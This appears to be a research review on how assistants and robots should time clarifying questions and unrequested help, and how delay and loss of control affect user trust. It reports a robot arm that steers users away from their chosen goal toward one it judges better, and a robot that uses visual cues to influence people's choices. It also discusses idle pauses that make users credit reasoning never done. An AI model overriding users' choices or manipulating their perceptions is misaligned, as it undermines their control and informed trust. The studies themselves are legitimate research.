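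Such training may still teach a model to notice when more thinking isn't helping. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports this effect in its title. Stopping is better than reasoning at length towards an unsupported answer, but the model still has to work out what information is missing, whether the user knows it, and how to ask for it.

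Models can learn these skills from tasks that leave something out and let a user supply it. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone made models either question every request or ask vaguely. Their training therefore rewards a model separately for recognising an ambiguous request and for asking a useful question. The reward for a question is

log P(answer | request, reply) - log P(answer | request)

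This has the same form as the benefit term for reasoning, but uses the user's reply instead of the model's thoughts. If the assistant gives tea and coffee equal probability, a truthful reply of "tea" scores 0.69 and "something hot" scores 0.

*SpeakRL* (2025) also adds rewards for clarifying questions to the reward for finishing the task, and reports that more tasks succeeded and conversations were shorter. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters learned to question a simulated user before another agent started on a software task. The agent then performed 88% as well as it did with a complete description. It did equally well when GPT-5, now an older model, asked the questions, but the small model asked 41% fewer.

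These results show that a model can learn to clarify, but they depend on how closely the missing information resembles what real people leave out. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, rather than omitting facts at random. A model trained on descriptions with random facts deleted may learn to spot a missing number but still overlook that a user who always drinks tea didn't think to mention it.

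Training also needs to account separately for the interruption a question causes. "Tea or coffee?" takes the model a handful of tokens, but it may interrupt the user for half a minute. If training penalizes only tokens, a question incurs almost no penalty and a long stretch of private reasoning incurs a large one, even when the user would much rather wait than be interrupted.

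## How do waiting and early help change a user's trust?

So far, c has measured only the harm that waiting does to the current task. But a user who finds the assistant slow or interfering may later ignore its help or stop using it. Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on the assistant when it might be wrong. If waiting or early help changes that willingness, the stopping rule should account for the change.

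A delay before the assistant responds, unrequested help and a loss of control can each affect trust, and each can occur without the others. An assistant that fills the kettle unasked helps early but leaves the user in charge. A robot arm that pulls the user's cup towards the tea shelf takes away some control, even if the user asked for help. Many experiments change more than one of these at once. In Javdani and colleagues' grasping study, for example, people felt less in control of the faster system, so their ratings do not show how much they valued speed alone.

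### Waiting for a reply

In an early experiment with a conversational robot, people most liked replies that came after one second, and their ratings levelled off at two seconds. Assistants that use language models often take longer. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people, most of them young, talk to nine characters in virtual reality, such as a hotel receptionist and a museum guide. A language model wrote the replies, which came after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds.

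People rated the characters as less competent when they replied after 6.5 seconds than after 1.5. They also felt more uncomfortable and were less willing to talk to the character again. At 4 seconds they noticed the slower reply, but their other ratings did not differ significantly from those at 1.5 seconds. Of the 54 people, 33 liked a character that had taken 6.5 seconds least, compared with the 18 that chance would predict.

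Some characters filled the pause with a thoughtful gesture and a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see". This made the longer delays seem shorter but did not significantly improve any other rating. The study's closest measure of trust was a single statement that the character was "reliable, competent, and interactive", which mixes three qualities.

A pause had the opposite effect in a larger experiment with typed requests. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people a chatbot to help with writing or advice, and made each person wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before every answer began to appear. On a scale from 1 to 7, the 2-second group rated the answers 5.76 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 in the 9-second group and 6.11 in the 20-second group. The 2-second group also found the answers less useful than the 9-second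 group did. All the answers came from GPT-4o, which did no extra work during the longer pauses.

Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 described it as the AI thinking or processing. About one in seven suspected a technical fault, most often after the longest waits. Trust, which the researchers measured with one statement about the information the chatbot provided, did not differ significantly between the groups.

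Several differences between the two experiments might explain the contrast. People expect quick replies in speech, where a few seconds of silence can seem like a breakdown. Maslych and colleagues' participants also experienced all three delays and could compare them, while each of Tan and colleagues' participants experienced only one. Nothing depended on how soon Tan and colleagues' participants finished, so a 20-second wait did them little harm.

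The effect of a wait also depends on what the assistant is doing. Across seven studies with 1,928 people, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found that people judged slow predictions from algorithms to be less accurate and were less willing to rely on them. The effect was reversed for human predictions. This sample is by far the largest discussed here, and willingness to rely on a prediction is closer to trust than a rating of thoughtfulness. According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), people think that prediction is easy for an algorithm, so they don't take its extra effort as a sign of quality. The paper also cites evidence that people prefer others' thinking time to match the difficulty of the task. If so, users will see a long pause as a fault when the assistant is choosing between tea and coffee,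 but might see it as care when the assistant is planning a week's menu.

Users may also respond to what they can see of an assistant's thinking. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people who saw a chatbot's "thinking" described the time it took as effort. Those who saw it thinking about their emotional needs felt that it was pausing to consider them. Those who saw expert reasoning said they trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to accept its suggestions. These are participants' own explanations, so they don't show how much of the effect came from the wait and how much from the displayed text.

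A designer could exploit this by adding pauses in which the assistant does nothing. Tan and colleagues warn that such pauses can lead users to credit a system with reasoning it never did, and they recommend telling users about deliberate pauses or letting them control the pace. A stopping rule should not count an idle pause as a benefit, because it does not improve the answer. The pause may even do harm, since users who trust the assistant too much are less likely to catch its mistakes, and an assistant that acts before the goal is clear relies on users to catch them.

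### Delay between a command and a movement

When a person steers a robot from a distance, a delay interrupts their own movement. Even a delay too short to notice in a chatbot makes them lose control. *High-Level Teleoperation System for Aerial Exploration of Indoor Environments* describes early experiments in which operators coped by moving a little, waiting to see the result, then moving again. Their performance worsened steadily and predictably as the delay grew. In other experiments, people could hardly adapt to a delay of even 0.3 seconds and no longer experienced the machine's movements as their own.

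Immediate touch feedback can help when visual feedback is delayed. *Sensory manipulation as a countermeasure to robot teleoperation delays* tested visual delays of up to a second. When operators felt a touch signal as they acted, they finished sooner and tended to perceive the visual delay as shorter. They also reported less frustration and more self-confidence, though self-confidence is not the same as trust in the robot.

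*Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* reports on interviews in which operators from four established fields were asked directly about trust. Some of them can work with delays as long as those between the Earth and the Moon, and still trust their machines enough to do the job. Except in surgery, the main reason was that the operators understood in engineering terms what their system could and couldn't do. This suggests a delay need not damage trust if the user knows its cause, although a new user of a household robot won't have these operators' training.

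### Asking for guidance over a slow connection

Asking the user takes longer when messages travel slowly, but it lets the user take part. *Worth the Wait* (Sousa Silva, Lieng and colleagues, 2023) studied this trade-off with a game in which a player needed supplies that a robot was collecting in another room. Every 50 seconds the robot reconsidered which supply to collect. When it found a better choice, one version announced the change, another asked for permission, and a third asked the player to choose among three options. The researchers added a delay of 0, 5 or 10 seconds to the connection. With a 10-second delay, each change of supply involved about 30 seconds of pauses, plus the time the player took to answer.

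The table shows the average time to finish the game and the robot's average rating as a teammate, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What the robot did | Time, no delay | Time, 10-second delay | Rating, no delay | Rating, 10-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced its choice | 376 s | 495 s | 3.93 | 2.33 |
| Asked for permission | 395 s | 589 s | 4.05 | 3.10 |
| Asked the player to choose | 434 s | 651 s | 4.13 | 3.83 |

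With the long delay, players spent 156 seconds more with the robot that asked them to choose than with the one that announced its choice, yet they rated it 1.5 points higher. The analysis covered 60 people, about 20 for each combination of delay and message. There was strong evidence that delay lowered the ratings and that asking raised them. The statistical test of whether asking also protects a robot's rating from the effect of delay was inconclusive.

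The robot could already make the best choice without help, so by the usual formula the players' answers had no value as information. The ratings suggest that being consulted can have value in itself, which the formula leaves out. However, the players received a fixed payment and lost nothing by finishing later. The ratings combined how good a teammate players thought the robot was with whether they would choose it again. Sousa Silva and colleagues did not measure trust and suggest that future studies should.

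### Help that nobody asked for

*Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution* (Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues, 2016) compared three ways for a robot to decide when to help. Eighteen people each prepared trays of food with all three versions of a two-armed robot, then ranked them. One version helped only when the person said "Robot, can you help me?" Another stepped in when the person had not made the expected progress in time. The third, proactive version took any useful action it could without getting in the person's way.

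| When the robot helped | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever it could | 13 | 1 |
| When the person called | 4 | 3 |
| When it detected a need | 1 | 14 |

The proactive robot gave the smoothest teamwork. People preferred calling for help to having a robot that waited to help until it detected a need, even though the more complex tray took significantly longer when they had to call than with either of the other versions.

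The robot that waited for signs of need may have been unpopular because it did so little. Some participants called it "lazy" or "hesitant". It averaged 1.2 of the four actions on one tray and 1.6 of the six on the other. The minimum was one, because each tray included an object that only the robot could reach. The other two versions did about half the work, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the help's timing from that of its amount. The questionnaire covered how helpful, natural and fluent the collaboration was and how well the robot followed the task, but not trust.

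Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, used a more demanding task. Eighteen people built a seven-layer tower of coloured bricks from memory. One brick in each layer was out of reach on the far side of the table. They built the tower once alone, once with a small robot that fetched bricks or gave colour reminders on request, and once with a robot that fetched each distant brick unasked and warned them of mistakes.

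People finished fastest alone, because they didn't have to wait for the robot. They took about equally long with the proactive robot and the one that waited for requests. Even so, 12 of the 18 participants preferred the proactive robot, five preferred the one that waited, and one preferred to work alone. Most apparently thought the saved effort was worth the extra time. Arreghini and colleagues contrast this result with a 2017 paper by Baraglia's group, in which, they say, most people wanted to control when the robot helped. The result agrees well with the 2016 ranking, where about the same share put the proactive robot first.

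Arreghini and colleagues measured trust with a single statement, "I trusted the robot". The average rating was 6.2 out of 7 for the robot that waited for requests and 6.5 for the proactive one, a small difference compared with the spread of the answers. People felt about equally in control of the outcome with both. The builder can still choose whether to use a brick the robot brings, so unrequested help of this kind need not feel like a loss of control.

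High trust can be misplaced. Participants working alone made six mistakes in total but thought they had made 12. With the robot that helped on request but didn't check their work, they made ten but thought they had made six. These numbers are too small to prove that the robot made people overconfident, but an average trust rating would not reveal such overconfidence.

Neither robot in these experiments had to infer the user's goal. Baraglia and colleagues programmed the finished tray into their robot, and an operator secretly controlled Arreghini and colleagues' robot. An assistant that has to infer the goal will sometimes bring the wrong item, and neither study shows how people would feel about unrequested help after such a mistake.

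### Anticipating and influencing

A robot can also anticipate what a person will do and adjust its own movements, without taking over any part of the job. Baraglia and colleagues cite early work by Hoffman and Breazeal, including a 2007 paper, which suggested that anticipation makes teamwork more efficient and fluent. In *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, Yang and Mavrogiannis (2026) tested a robot that helps someone carry a large object past obstacles. They trained it on recordings of pairs of people carrying things together to predict where the object would go next. In 108 trials, it reduced the physical work between person and robot by 59% and the time by 13%, compared with a robot that simply yielded to the person's pushes. Compared with a robot that planned ahead without the learned predictions, the reductions were 20% and 7%. These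 figures measure effort and speed, which can improve without any change in trust.

*Visual Proactivity* (2026) distinguishes anticipation from proactivity, a stronger kind of initiative. In its experiment, a person carries an object to one of four places where a robot can receive it. An anticipatory robot predicts which place the person will choose and plans its movement accordingly, while a proactive robot uses visual cues to influence that choice. The proactive robot may make the handover more efficient, but partly by changing what the person does.

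Initiative does not suit every group or task. In *When May I Help You?*, Vitry, Maeder and colleagues (2026) had pairs of people solve an escape room with a humanoid robot. The success rate was 93% when the robot spoke only when addressed and 71% when it also contributed unasked. The paper presents this difference as descriptive, so it may be due to chance. Differences were clearer when the researchers took participants' experience and personality into account. For example, people who had used language models solved the early puzzles faster with the robot that waited. The questionnaires measured general impressions of the robot, such as its warmth and competence.

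People may also prefer a robot that makes them uneasy. In *Impact of Robot Initiative on Human-Robot Collaboration*, users preferred a robot that decided for itself when to help over one that needed an instruction for each action, even though they were more afraid of it. A designer who measures trust by preference would miss that fear.

### Losing control

*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) studied control in a setup where delay and unasked help interfered very little. Twenty-four people used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards an object. The arm blended their command with its own, where α was the robot's share, but it moved only while they pushed the joystick, and mostly at the speed they set. The robot could therefore change the direction of a movement but not start one.

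Participants rated four statements about their sense of agency, the feeling that one's own actions cause what happens. One statement, for example, was about whether the arm had moved as they wanted. As the robot's share (α) rose, their ratings fell and the arm's path to the object became shorter. Across 120 trials, longer paths were associated with a stronger sense of agency (r = 0.52). The robot's share affected both, so this correlation does not show that inefficiency makes people feel in control. In some trials with a high α, the path was close to the shortest possible and the agency score was still above the neutral point.

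Next, participants could set α themselves with a dial. In 54% of trials the average setting was close to 0.5, in 20% it was around 1, and in 5% it was 0. But the dial started at 0.5, which may have influenced the choice, and participants kept the same setting throughout the task in two thirds of trials. The researchers had also told participants that speed didn't matter. The settings are therefore weak evidence of how much help people want, particularly when they are in a hurry.

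Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could estimate the user's loss of agency during movement from the angle between the user's command and the arm's actual motion. Suppose the user pushes left while the robot plans to move forward at the same speed. The angle is about 18 degrees if α, the robot's share of control, is 0.25, 45 degrees if it is 0.5 and 72 degrees if it is 0.75. Larger angles tended to go with lower agency scores. However, people steer differently when a robot assists them. Someone who has given up and pushes wherever the arm is already going would produce an angle of zero while feeling little control.

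The wish for control does not seem to come only from unfamiliarity. Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, in which a fully automatic arm took much less effort to use than manual control but had a lower average satisfaction score at the end. They also cite experiments in which more automation increased the sense of agency, so automation does not always reduce it. They warn against applying their results directly to people with disabilities, who may experience agency differently.

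### Steering the user towards a better goal

Most shared-control systems assume that the user has chosen the right goal. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) dropped this assumption. Their robot arm helps to clear two bottles from a table and knows that one is better to pick up first, perhaps because the other is too heavy. If the user steers towards the worse one, the robot may move the other way to see whether the user follows. It estimates from the joystick commands what the user wants and how readily the user adapts. It heads for the better bottle if the user seems willing to switch, and gives in if the user insists.

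The robot earns 11 for the better bottle and 10 for the other, and loses 0.32 for each step on which it seems to pursue a different goal from the user's. If the user never gives way, the robot can gain at most 1 by insisting. Ignoring the model's discount for later rewards, that gain outweighs three steps of open disagreement, which subtract 0.96, but not four, which subtract 1.28.

In the experiment, 51 people first said which bottle they wanted, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better choice. One group worked with the adapting robot, another with one that followed the user's preference, and a third with one that always went for the better bottle. With the adapting robot, nine of 16 people ended up at the better bottle on the last of three attempts. With the robot that followed the user's preference, 15 of 17 kept to their first choice every time.

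The researchers measured trust with two statements, that the robot was trustworthy and that the participant trusted it to do the right thing at the right time. The adapting robot averaged 3.94 out of 5. Participants trusted it significantly more than the robot that always went its own way (p = 0.010), and not significantly less than the robot that followed them. But the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a real difference of nearly half a point between the adapting and following robots. The researchers also told people in those two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their commands. The paper mentions no such warning for the group whose robot always went its own way, so surprise may explain part of that group's lower trust.

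### Trust in the stopping rule

A stopping rule can use Nikolaidis and colleagues' penalty for disagreement because it is in the same units as the value of the goals. But the researchers chose the value of 0.32 and did not derive it from how people felt or what they did later. The drinks example shows why the size of such a penalty matters. The table gives the lead at which the assistant should serve if its behaviour lowers the value of its future help as well as affecting the present drink.

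| Loss of future value | Patient user (c = 0.5) | User in a hurry (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| 0.3 for each step of waiting | 1 | 1 |
| 5 for a wrong drink | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 for any drink served unasked | 2 | 1 |

The assistant should act sooner if waiting damages trust and wait longer if mistakes do. A fixed penalty for intruding does not affect the timing, because it is the same whenever the assistant serves. An intrusion penalty would delay the drink only if people minded unasked help more when it came early. A fixed penalty does make asking more attractive. If a question still subtracts 1, the assistant should serve without asking only when its belief exceeds 0.967, up from 0.933.

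The experiments do not provide these numbers. The response-time studies suggest that the penalty for delay is not constant. It may be close to zero for the first few seconds, and it depends on whether the user is talking, typing or steering. In the study by Sousa Silva and colleagues, players rated the robot 1.5 points higher when a game with a slow connection took 156 seconds longer, but nobody knows how much future help a rating point is worth. A preference shows at most that one option is worth more than another. For 17 of the 18 builders in the study by Arreghini and colleagues, one version of the robot's help was worth more than the extra time it took, but the study does not show how much more.

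To measure these penalties, researchers could let people give up money or wait longer to turn early help off. They would need to vary delay, unasked help and control separately, and to include a robot that sometimes pursues the wrong goal. They would also need to follow people for longer, because nearly all of these experiments lasted a single session, and a loss of trust matters mainly for what the user does the next time the assistant offers to help.
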